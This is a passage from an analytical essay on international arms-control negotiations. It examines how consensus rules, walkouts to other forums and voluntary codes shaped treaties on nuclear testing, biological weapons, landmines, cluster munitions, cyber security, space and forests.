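Andrabi had a point about the early 1990s, when the same Conference, under the same rule, moved quickly on a nuclear test ban. Its members adopted a negotiating mandate on 25 January 1994 (text preserved by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group). By the end of that year's session they had a draft with rival wordings in brackets, and Shannon praised their "speed and vigour" (Conference on Disarmament, 1994). In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty set 1996 as the deadline for the ban. By then the nuclear powers had stopped testing or were finishing their last series, so the ban would restrict them less than it once would have.

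India had called for a test ban since 1954, but in June 1996 it announced that it would not sign the draft treaty. It objected that the draft did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date, and that it banned explosions but still let those powers improve their weapons through laboratory experiments and computer simulation. India also objected to a clause that made its own ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect, which it regarded as pressure on a state that had already refused.

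In August 1996 India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, first in the negotiating committee and then in the full Conference on Disarmament. The treaty's supporters got around this in about three weeks. Belgium submitted the text to the Conference as a national paper, which made it an official document, and Australia put the identical text before the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

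The sponsors of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty left its text unchanged because any amendment could have reopened bargains among the states that had accepted it. They therefore kept Article XIV, which India had objected to. It requires 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it enters into force. All 44 had taken part in the Conference on Disarmament's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had pressed for a condition that would include India, Israel and Pakistan. India could no longer block the text, but any of the 44 states, including India, can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it, and no majority can overrule that state.

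Thirty years later, nine of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty before it can enter into force are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), it did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, far more than most treaties need to enter into force. Article XIV provides for conferences to speed up ratification, but they can decide only by consensus and cannot drop a state from the list of 44.

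The test ban's drafters could have required a number of ratifications without naming any state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came out of the same Conference, required ratification by any 65 states. Once that number was close, states that had not ratified had a reason to hurry, since if they stayed out they would have no say in the new inspection body and would face limits on trade in certain chemicals. The United States ratified four days before that convention entered into force in April 1997, and Russia followed in November. Under the test ban's clause, a named state that holds out faces no such deadline, because the treaty cannot enter into force without it.

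A simpler entry-into-force clause would have brought the test ban into effect long ago. But seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have either not ratified the treaty or withdrawn their ratification, so it would have bound mostly states that were never going to test. Having the treaty in force might have put more pressure on states outside it, and would have let the parties demand inspections on one another's territory, which they cannot do now.

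Nuclear testing has become rare although the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests after 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty. The signatories' duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose may have contributed to the decline, and so may the monitoring stations that a preparatory organisation already runs. But several powers had stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature in 1996, so it doesn't explain the whole decline. The restraint is not secure either, since both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

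India openly refused the test ban treaty in 1996. It took the same position in Geneva and New York and gave reasons that others could check against the text. The reversal looks suspicious because India had long supported a test ban, and its own tests in May 1998 suggest that it also wanted to keep the option of testing, which had not been its main public argument. China comes closer to meeting the second test, rejecting terms that one has asked for. It pressed for a clause that required many other countries to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and has not ratified it itself. But a government that fears its rivals will test has an ordinary reason to want them bound first, which would explain both the clause and the failure to ratify. In the United States, the obstacle was domestic. President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate voted it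 down in 1999.

### The protocol on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a large weapons programme, as the Russian government admitted in 1992. In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to draft a binding protocol that would include ways to check compliance. The group's mandate did not lapse every year, unlike those of the Conference on Disarmament's committees.

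The group met from January 1995 until August 2001. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another party accused them of a breach. A new organisation would have run the system.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the text and that redrafting could not fix it. Vaccine plants use much the same equipment as weapons plants, so the United States thought visits would seldom catch a state that cheated but would expose the secrets of pharmaceutical companies and defence laboratories. The group broke up in August without even agreeing on a report.

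States still disagreed about the protocol when the United States rejected it. Iran and China wanted it to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment, but Western governments refused. Russia wanted definitions and quantity limits that others thought would make cheating easier to hide. After the American statement, none of these states had to say whether it would have accepted Tóth's compromise.

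On the last day of the parties' review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The others would not agree, and the conference adjourned for a year. In November 2002 it settled on annual meetings to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on subjects such as criminal laws, the security of dangerous germs, and codes of conduct for scientists. The parties renewed this arrangement several times. They have never formally ended the group's mandate, but the group has not met since 2001.

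The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did not take up verification again until December 2022, when they created a working group that may consider legally binding measures. The group decides by consensus and can only make recommendations. In December 2024 its members came close to recommending two new bodies, one to channel technical assistance and one to follow advances in science, but failed to reach consensus. They had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but that date has passed and the convention still has no verification protocol. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that a stronger convention must now also cover risks that AI makes possible and threats to agriculture.

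The American rejection of July 2001 does not meet the definition of stalling, because the United States told the other parties plainly that waiting for a better draft was useless. The proposal to end the mandate went further, because it would have stopped the others from continuing in that group without the United States. Protecting trade secrets did not require this, since the United States could have declined to join the protocol. The annual meetings are a better candidate for a substitute that postponed a rule, because they occupied the parties for two decades under a mandate that excluded negotiation. Still, the states that wanted a protocol agreed to them, probably because the alternative in 2002 was no meetings at all, and some of the work on national laws was useful in itself.

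### The case for consensus, and the record

Governments defend the consensus rule mainly by arguing that disarmament affects their survival, so a state will accept limits on its weapons only if others cannot impose them by a vote. Governments often treat consensus as the default even where the rules let them vote, according to *What can be done to support meaningful and inclusive disarmament outcomes* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. UNODA attributes this preference to the legitimacy that consensus is thought to give an agreement, and to the belief that states will carry out only what they have accepted. The states whose weapons matter might leave a body that could outvote them, so the rule also keeps them in the talks.

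At the General Assembly in 2025, Türkiye's delegate credited the Conference on Disarmament with the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the test ban, according to a United Nations transcript. That is slightly generous, because a predecessor body negotiated the biological weapons convention and India stopped the Conference from adopting the test ban. But the chemical weapons convention is strong evidence that a body where every member has a veto can produce a serious treaty. It bans the weapons, provides for intrusive inspections, and has been joined by nearly every state. Later talks failed under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference, which depended on whether the important members wanted the treaty.

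The test ban treaty also supports part of the defence of consensus, since its sponsors outvoted India, which still has not joined. But a state's agreement during negotiations was a poor guide to whether it would later bind itself. The United States and China accepted the text in Geneva, voted for it in New York and signed it, but neither has ratified it.

The defence is weakest where members apply the rule to procedure. A treaty's terms may well affect a state's security, but the state can protect itself by refusing to join. Choosing a chair, admitting an observer or renewing last year's committee much less obviously affects its security. Pakistan could reply that opening talks creates pressure to accept their result, and that a treaty made without Pakistan would still isolate the country. Those are real disadvantages, but the consensus rule, as the Conference applies it, lets one state avoid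 them by preventing the other 64 from negotiating there, even on a text that would bind only those who chose to ratify it.

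## What happened when states left a blocked forum?

A few weeks after the test ban's sponsors took it to the General Assembly, Canada moved negotiations on landmines out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This was the first of four cases between 1996 and 2017 in which a consensus body failed to produce an arms treaty and states adopted one elsewhere. Canada, and later Norway for cluster munitions, invited willing governments to conferences outside the United Nations. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons worked through the General Assembly.

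| Treaty | Blocked forum | Who led the move | From departure to adoption | Support | Major military powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | CCW | Canada, with Norway, Austria and others | 11 months | 122 states signed in December 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | CCW | Norway, with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and others | 18 months | 107 governments adopted it; 94 signed in December 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
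| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | UN conference working by consensus | Kenya, Britain and other sponsors | 5 days | 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions | Russia and India; the United States signed but said in 2019 that it would not ratify; China joined in 2020 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | 6½ months | 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention | All nine nuclear-armed states |

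These times make leaving look faster than it was. Campaigners had worked for a landmine ban since 1992, and the General Assembly had begun work on the arms trade in 2006. The figure for the nuclear treaty is measured from the Assembly's vote to open negotiations, and would be about two years if measured from the failed review conference of 2015.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on antipersonnel mines but did not ban the mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban. The final conference, in Oslo, could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay in complying. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, it could have blocked any text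 that lacked those terms.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used in atrocities. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption at a UN conference on 28 March 2013. The General Assembly had convened the conference and asked for a report on the outcome, so the treaty's sponsors could put the same text to a vote in the Assembly on 2 April. The United States voted for it, while Russia, China and India abstained.

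The nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 negotiations that produced a treaty banning possession of nuclear weapons. The treaty has been in force since January 2021, but it binds only states that have no nuclear weapons.

### The cluster munitions treaty and its rival

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. In 2006 Israel fired as many as four million submunitions into Lebanon, and up to one million did not explode, according to UN officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Talks Gain Steam*.

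At the CCW's review conference that November, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate on these weapons. Norway then announced its own talks, much as Canada had done ten years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions* also draws this parallel. In February 2007, 46 states met in Oslo and agreed to finish a treaty by the end of 2008, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Documents from the process on Cluster Munitions*. The United States did not attend, but within months it was asking for the CCW mandate it had opposed. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* attributes this change to the Oslo process.

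The CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In November 2007 they settled for a mandate to "negotiate a proposal", and one delegate asked whether a marriage proposal would do, according to Human Rights Watch (2007), a campaign group that helped lead the push for a ban on cluster munitions. Six months later, governments in the Oslo process adopted their treaty in Dublin. It exempts a few advanced weapons whose submunitions each find a single target, including models made by Germany and by France and Sweden.

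For some governments, leaving the CCW was also a way to put pressure on it. In a leaked cable, the US Embassy in Oslo (2007) reported that Norway's defence ministry would consider returning to the CCW if the talks could make progress there, although the foreign ministry had taken a harder line.

### What the leaked cables show

WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in 2010, and several describe the CCW talks from the inside. The most detailed, US Mission Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) Meetings and Cluster Munitions Negotiations* (2008), reports on the CCW session held a month before the Oslo treaty opened for signature.

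The Danish chairman had based his draft on texts that the Security Council's five permanent members had worked out among themselves. His draft let states keep making and using a cluster munition if it met any one of three standards: a safeguard in each submunition against later explosion, a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, or the design limits in the Oslo treaty. The 1 per cent standard essentially copied a policy that the Pentagon had adopted that June. The American delegation refused any deadline for destroying stockpiles. It learned from Israel, South Korea, India and others that some states would insist on 20 years to comply, and it promised to support them, although ten years would have been enough for the United States.

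Costa Rica then read out a statement in which 25 countries rejected the draft because it did not go far enough towards a ban. According to the American delegation, some of them privately admitted they would have refused any protocol at that point, since a deal in Geneva would have overshadowed the signing in Oslo. If so, it was the ban's supporters who were stalling. But the delegation was explaining a failure to its superiors and had reason to blame the other side.

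These cables suggest that the United States was trying to dilute the rule more than to stall the talks. The American delegation bargained over detailed wording, thought agreement more likely in 2009, and wanted Washington to complain to Canada about a negotiator it found obstructive. A government interested only in delay would have had little reason to do this. But the rule the United States wanted would have matched its existing policy and given other producers two decades to comply. The United States had also opposed any CCW negotiation until the Oslo process began. The same president was in office throughout, so a change of government does not explain the reversal.

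The United States also tried to limit the Oslo treaty. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, other cables show that it lobbied allies over joint operations. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2010), which led the campaign for the ban, cites a cable about a failed US attempt to stop Afghanistan from signing.

Washington publicly argued for the CCW on the grounds that it included all the major military powers and holders of large stockpiles, according to talking points from the US State Department (2008). This was true, and it is a serious argument for negotiating there. Norwegian officials told the US Embassy Oslo (2007) that one of their aims was to bring in African countries outside the CCW, because they feared that the weapons would spread there. The two tracks could therefore have complemented each other, with one restricting the main producers and the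 other preventing new users.

Russia was also an obstacle in the CCW talks. In January 2008 an Australian official complained to American diplomats of "Russian stonewalling" there, according to US Embassy Canberra's *Cluster Munitions* (2008). By November the American delegation thought Russia and China might accept a protocol, although both had objections.

### Why the weaker protocol failed in 2011

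The CCW talks continued for three years after the Oslo treaty opened for signature. Their final draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could keep newer ones that met safety requirements, and could continue to use those that did not for up to 12 years after ratification.

The United States strongly supported the draft, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support. American officials said the 1980 rule alone would prohibit more than two million of their weapons. The Russian delegation said complying would cost producers billions of dollars. Even so, Pakistan called the cut-off date arbitrary and discriminatory.

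More than 50 states refused the protocol on 25 November 2011. Most of them had signed the Oslo treaty, and they objected that the draft would give legal approval to weapons they had just banned. Norway's delegate, Steffen Kongstad, argued that a munition's age did not change its effects, since about 90 per cent of the victims were civilians whatever the year of production. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, thought the draft was a step back from existing legal standards, according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*.

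Several delegations also complained about the procedure. According to a United Nations record, Ecuador's delegate said the negotiators had ignored its objections and treated some states as more important than others. Austria, Mexico and Norway had submitted an alternative text that July, but it had fewer binding duties than the chair's draft and did not define a cluster munition. The conference never seriously debated the alternative.

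Some of the opponents were open to a second treaty. Ireland's government told the Irish parliament that it had been ready to accept a protocol that bound the producers and was compatible with the ban (Oireachtas, 2012). Australia and Germany, which had signed the Oslo treaty, were willing to work with the chair's text.

The protocol would have failed even under a two-thirds rule if every party had voted. The CCW had 114 parties at the time, and 50 objected to the text. If the other 64 had all supported it, it would have had 56 per cent of the vote. In this case the consensus rule helped the states that wanted the stronger treaty, because it let them stop a weaker one from competing with it.

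It is harder to say whether they were right to stop the protocol. Parties to the Oslo treaty would have kept their stricter duties whatever the protocol allowed. Without it, producers outside that treaty had no specific rule to follow. Groves and Bromund made a broader case for the CCW track in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011), a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They called the Oslo treaty unverifiable and unenforceable, and favoured a CCW protocol that took account of military needs.

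Supporters of the ban replied that the protocol would have removed few weapons that anyone planned to use. One diplomat doubted that the United States would ever fire weapons more than 30 years old, and existing American policy already met or exceeded much of the draft. But Russia has since used both old stocks and new models of cluster munitions in Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Some may have been old enough to fall under the 1980 rule, though the rule would have prevented their use only if Russia had ratified the protocol and obeyed it in wartime.

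Relying on voluntary policy also had a drawback. In 2011 the United States said it would keep to its own policy of not using munitions with failure rates above 1 per cent after 2018, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017. The protocol would have been nearly as permissive, because its 12-year deferral would have let the United States use such munitions until 2025 if it had ratified in 2013.

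### What the treaties achieved without the major powers

Most compliance figures come from annual reports by the campaigns that promoted these treaties. These campaigns have an interest in showing that the treaties work, but they also report breaches and withdrawals.

Members of the mine and cluster munitions treaties have largely given up the banned weapons. By 2026, 94 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, and 157 of its 162 parties reported no stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and Mines Action Canada (2026) found no confirmed case of a state using, producing or transferring the weapons after joining. The failed protocol would have banned more American munitions than all those members had destroyed,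 although it is unclear how many the United States would have retired anyway.

The landmine trade also shrank outside the treaty. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines; 15 now produce them or reserve the option to. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with this fall and with a virtual end to transfers. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years earlier. But the decline fits the view that a ban can make a weapon harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, even for states that have not joined.

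With cluster munitions, that wider restraint has weakened. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, and Israel said in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped too, but in September 2025 Israel agreed to make them for the United States under a three-year contract. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the United States notified Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send nearly 50,000 more from Türkiye, partly through a company in Bulgaria, which is a party to the treaty.

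Handicap International also reports that 138 states, 25 of them outside the treaty, voted for the annual General Assembly resolution supporting it in December 2025. Only Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, the United States for the first time. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Attacks in Myanmar and Ukraine caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties recorded in 2025. The treaty has therefore stopped its members from using cluster munitions, but most recorded casualties now occur in wars between forces it does not bind.

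A treaty without the major powers can do more when many countries make or use the weapon, as with landmines, because its members then account for much of the production and use. The nuclear prohibition treaty covers no existing arsenals, so it has to rely on moral and political pressure. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, because a testing treaty without the United States and China would not cover most leading developers. The Ottawa and Oslo precedents are more relevant to proposals to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, since many countries could make such weapons.

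### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and at least 47 countries condemned its decision. That summer Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. These were that treaty's first withdrawals, and each took effect six months after notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the five countries cited the security situation in their region.

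Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these mines would equal more than a quarter of the number that all members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines, some delivered by drone.

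On one reading, these treaties held only while their members felt safe. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, and five of them have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. This pattern is hard to explain by anything but the Russian threat. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when the risk of war seemed much lower. Four of the five never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

Norway, the sixth, has stayed in both treaties. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty during a conflict. The five countries that left were about 3 per cent of the treaty's members. It still constrains them, because they destroyed their stocks and must now pay to rebuild them. Finland will not start producing mines until about three years after giving notice.

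The two readings fit different groups of states. Fear of Russia explains the European withdrawals better than a general loss of faith in the ban does, while the fall in production and trade suggests that the treaty influenced some countries that never joined. But the treaty did little to restrain states that came to expect an invasion. Ukraine broke the rule while still bound by it, and the five states that withdrew did so before anyone had attacked them.

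## Do rival and voluntary tracks replace treaties or prepare them?

The governments that met in Ottawa and Oslo opened a second track to get a stronger treaty than they could get in the first. Other governments open one to compete with a rival's proposal, or to offer voluntary rules to states that refuse binding ones. Some of these tracks later led to treaties, but others have run for decades without one.

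### Two cyber groups, then one

Russia first raised information security in the UN General Assembly in 1998 and has since called for a treaty on how states use computer networks against one another. The United States and most European governments prefer voluntary norms. They argue that international law already applies, that nobody could verify compliance with such a treaty, and that some governments would use it to justify censorship.

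From 2004 the UN General Assembly assigned cybersecurity to small groups of government experts, who worked by consensus. The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017, mainly because its members disagreed over how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyber operations.

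In December 2018 the Assembly created two groups on the subject. A Russian resolution, passed by 119 votes to 46, set up a working group open to every UN member. An American one, passed by 138 to 12, set up another expert group, with 25 members. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 states voted for both. Many governments evidently did not see the two groups as alternatives, or did not want to offend either sponsor.

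Both groups finished in the spring of 2021 and endorsed the 2015 norms, and neither proposed a treaty. The open group's report had the support of the whole UN membership, while the experts' report gave more detailed guidance on applying each norm. Russia had already obtained a resolution for a second open group, to run until 2025. Later in 2021, it and the United States sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports and supported the new group, and the Assembly set up no more expert groups. The duplication took up delegates' time for about two years, but it is hard to show that it delayed a treaty, because the United States had opposed one before the second group existed.

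The same governments then disagreed about what should follow in 2025. France, Egypt and others proposed a permanent programme to help states apply the norms, while Russia wanted a permanent group that could work towards binding rules. On 11 July 2025 they agreed by consensus on a single body, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six expert groups and two open ones before it. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes it as the UN's first permanent body on the subject, but thinks technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the work on norms.

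The Mechanism may discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries. It meets in full every year, has two smaller thematic groups and will hold a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. It takes all its decisions by consensus, as its chair explained in Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. It cannot bind states. Members can argue for a treaty there, as Russia did at the first full session in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian association. But they would need a further decision to negotiate one, which a single objection would block.

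The need for consensus weakened even the voluntary part of the 2025 agreement. Many delegations had wanted the final report to include a checklist for applying the norms, and Digital Watch reports that they were disappointed when it was removed. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) questions whether states conceded too much to reach consensus. A preparatory meeting in 2026 then ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*, although the July session went ahead.

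The voluntary norms have stood in place of a treaty for eleven years, but the states that prefer them have said openly that they do not want a treaty, so they are refusing more than stalling. Russia's conduct is harder to judge because it has consistently asked for a treaty, but in bodies where it knew the United States could refuse, and Western governments accuse it of breaking the existing norms.

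### A second treaty on cybercrime

Russia had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 already required its parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and to help each other obtain electronic evidence. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States has, but Russia never signed. It objected mainly to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored abroad without asking the other country's government, as long as someone entitled to disclose the data consents.

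In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed. The United States and the European Union's members voted against. This was competitive regime creation, since the new convention would rival the existing Budapest Convention. The opponents could not stop the talks by objecting, because the drafting committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. They took part instead, obtained human-rights safeguards and kept many of the offences close to those in the Budapest Convention. Near the end, Iran asked for votes to delete some of the safeguards and lost.

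The UN General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention without a vote in December 2024, five years after authorising the talks. It will enter into force after 40 ratifications. The European Union and Britain signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. More than ten countries joined the older Budapest Convention while the UN talks were under way, so the rival treaty did not displace it.

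The cyber norms and the cybercrime convention had largely the same supporters and opponents. Russia got a treaty from the committee that could vote but has not got one from the bodies that need consensus. The decision rule explains only part of this difference, because almost every government wants help catching criminals, while few want limits on their own intelligence services.

### Space weapons: a treaty and a code that both failed

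In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, which they revised in 2014. It would ban placing weapons in orbit and using force against satellites, but not building or testing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. It left verification to a possible later agreement. In January 2007 China had used such a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites, creating thousands of pieces of debris.

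American officials therefore saw the draft as a diversion. It would have banned weapons in orbit that the United States might want for missile defence, while letting China and Russia keep the missiles that most threatened American satellites. The choice of forum made them more suspicious. The Conference had not started negotiating any treaty since the 1990s, so China and Russia could propose one there with little risk of having to conclude it.

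In December 2008 the European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct under which states would avoid damaging satellites, limit debris and give notice of risky manoeuvres. Russia and China replied that voluntary measures could not replace a treaty. Other governments objected that the EU had written the code outside the UN, and that its exception for destroying satellites in self-defence seemed to accept fighting in space. When the EU called a meeting in New York in July 2015 to finish the text, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa insisted that any negotiation needed a UN mandate, and the code was never adopted.

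The treaty made no progress in the years after the code collapsed in 2015, which suggests that the obstacles were verification and disagreement over which weapons to ban, rather than the code. A voluntary commitment has since gained more support than either the code or the treaty. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and that December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, partly because the promise lets the United States keep the missiles it has already tested.

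The rivalry also produced duplicate groups, as in cyber security. In 2023 the Assembly approved two working groups on space security, one proposed by Britain and one by Russia, and merged them a year later.

### The Forum on Forests

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, the United States, Canada and European governments wanted a treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused because they regarded forests as national resources and wanted to know who would pay for leaving them standing. Governments settled for a set of principles whose title begins "Non-legally binding". Two temporary UN bodies continued the discussion until 2000 without agreeing on a treaty, which by then both the United States and Brazil opposed.

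Governments then created the UN Forum on Forests, which first met in June 2001. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, delegates at the Forum's 2005 session set four goals, including reversing the loss of forest cover. They also agreed in principle to negotiate later what a voluntary code, or a similar understanding between governments, should cover. They adopted a non-binding instrument in 2007.

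In 2020 Dimitrov used the Forum as a main example of an empty institution, a body that states create but give no power to act. He argued that such bodies hide a failed negotiation, because governments can announce a new institution instead of admitting that they did not agree. They also reduce pressure for a working institution, because governments can tell campaigners and other states that a body already deals with the subject. This may suit both sides, since states that opposed a forest treaty could accept a forum with no power over them, while states that wanted a treaty kept the subject under discussion.

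The Forum's design fits his description. It cannot set binding rules, and it currently works in two-year cycles, holding a technical session in the first year and making decisions in the second (Congo Basin Forest Partnership, 2025). Its members view it more favorably than he does. In a draft resolution for its midterm review, the UN Forum on Forests (2024) welcomed the progress it and its partners had made. The world's net forest loss has fallen by more than half since the 1990s, according to FAO figures, but national policies and tree planting could explain that without the Forum.

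It is harder to show that the Forum prevented a treaty. States had twice failed to agree on one before the Forum existed, so the weak body may have resulted from their disagreement rather than caused it. From 2011, European governments also tried to negotiate their own binding forest agreement, and those talks failed even though they did not need the consent of Brazil or the United States. Dimitrov could reply that without the Forum there would have been more public pressure to try again, and we cannot tell from the record whether that is true.

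The Copenhagen Accord, another of Dimitrov's examples, suggests that a voluntary text can prepare a treaty. Leaders wrote it at the 2009 climate summit after failing to agree on a treaty, and it looked like a cover for that failure. It had no legal force, and countries submitted their own emission pledges under it. The accord became a model for the Paris Agreement of 2015, a treaty also built around national pledges. Its weakness partly survived, because the Paris Agreement does not oblige states to meet their targets.

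### Voluntary rules that became treaties

In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on outer space. No state could claim the Moon or any part of space as its territory, and governments would be responsible for what their citizens and companies did there. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban private activity in space and the United States had refused, so they compromised on the second rule, under which private operators would need their government's authorisation and supervision.

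In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty on outer space, and by January 1967 the Outer Space Treaty was open for signature. It repeated most of the UN General Assembly's 1963 declaration of principles on outer space and added new duties, including a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Assembly had already asked for in another 1963 resolution. The treaty entered into force that October. Negotiators could work quickly because they were mainly turning agreed sentences into law. It is less clear that the declaration made the treaty possible, since the two governments already agreed on the rules in 1963 and could perhaps have signed a treaty then.

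The trade in dangerous pesticides provides better evidence for such an effect. In 1989 the FAO and the UN Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent to their voluntary codes on chemicals. When governments had banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons, the two organisations could list it and send information about it to every participating country. Each country then recorded whether it would accept imports, and exporting governments were to make sure their companies complied with that decision.

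By the time negotiators finished the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, about 150 countries were taking part in the voluntary procedure, and the convention took over all 27 chemicals on the procedure's list. States then ran the new version voluntarily until the convention entered into force in 2004. In the earlier model with five states, a working code made a treaty less attractive because there was less left to gain. Here the code also made a treaty easier to adopt, because governments had already set up the offices and exporters had already adapted. This may be why states still wanted a treaty even though the code worked.

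Some obstacles remained after the procedure became binding. The parties can add a chemical to the list only by consensus. A few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006, even though a listing would only require exporters to respect the importing country's decision and would not ban the trade.

### When voluntary rules help binding ones

International lawyers often call binding rules hard law and voluntary ones soft law. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that the difference is one of degree. In their account, a rule is harder if it creates a legal obligation, is worded precisely, and gives an outside body the power to interpret or enforce it. A treaty can therefore be soft in practice. The Paris Agreement, for instance, is binding in form but lets each country choose its own target.

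Abbott and Snidal argued that states may choose soft rules over a treaty because they give up less sovereignty, can agree more quickly, or do not yet know what a good rule would require. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, quote their view that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable in its own right. In later work, Abbott and Snidal described three routes to stronger cooperation. States can begin with a loose framework treaty and add detail, begin with a few members and admit more, or begin with a voluntary text and make it binding.

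Shaffer and Pollack objected that this literature mostly studied cases where the powerful states wanted the same thing. They expected voluntary and binding rules to support each other in those cases. In the talks on the ozone layer and on bribery, for example, the United States took the lead, the first texts were voluntary, and binding treaties followed once European governments were convinced. If researchers draw mainly on such successes, they will overestimate how often a voluntary text leads to a treaty.

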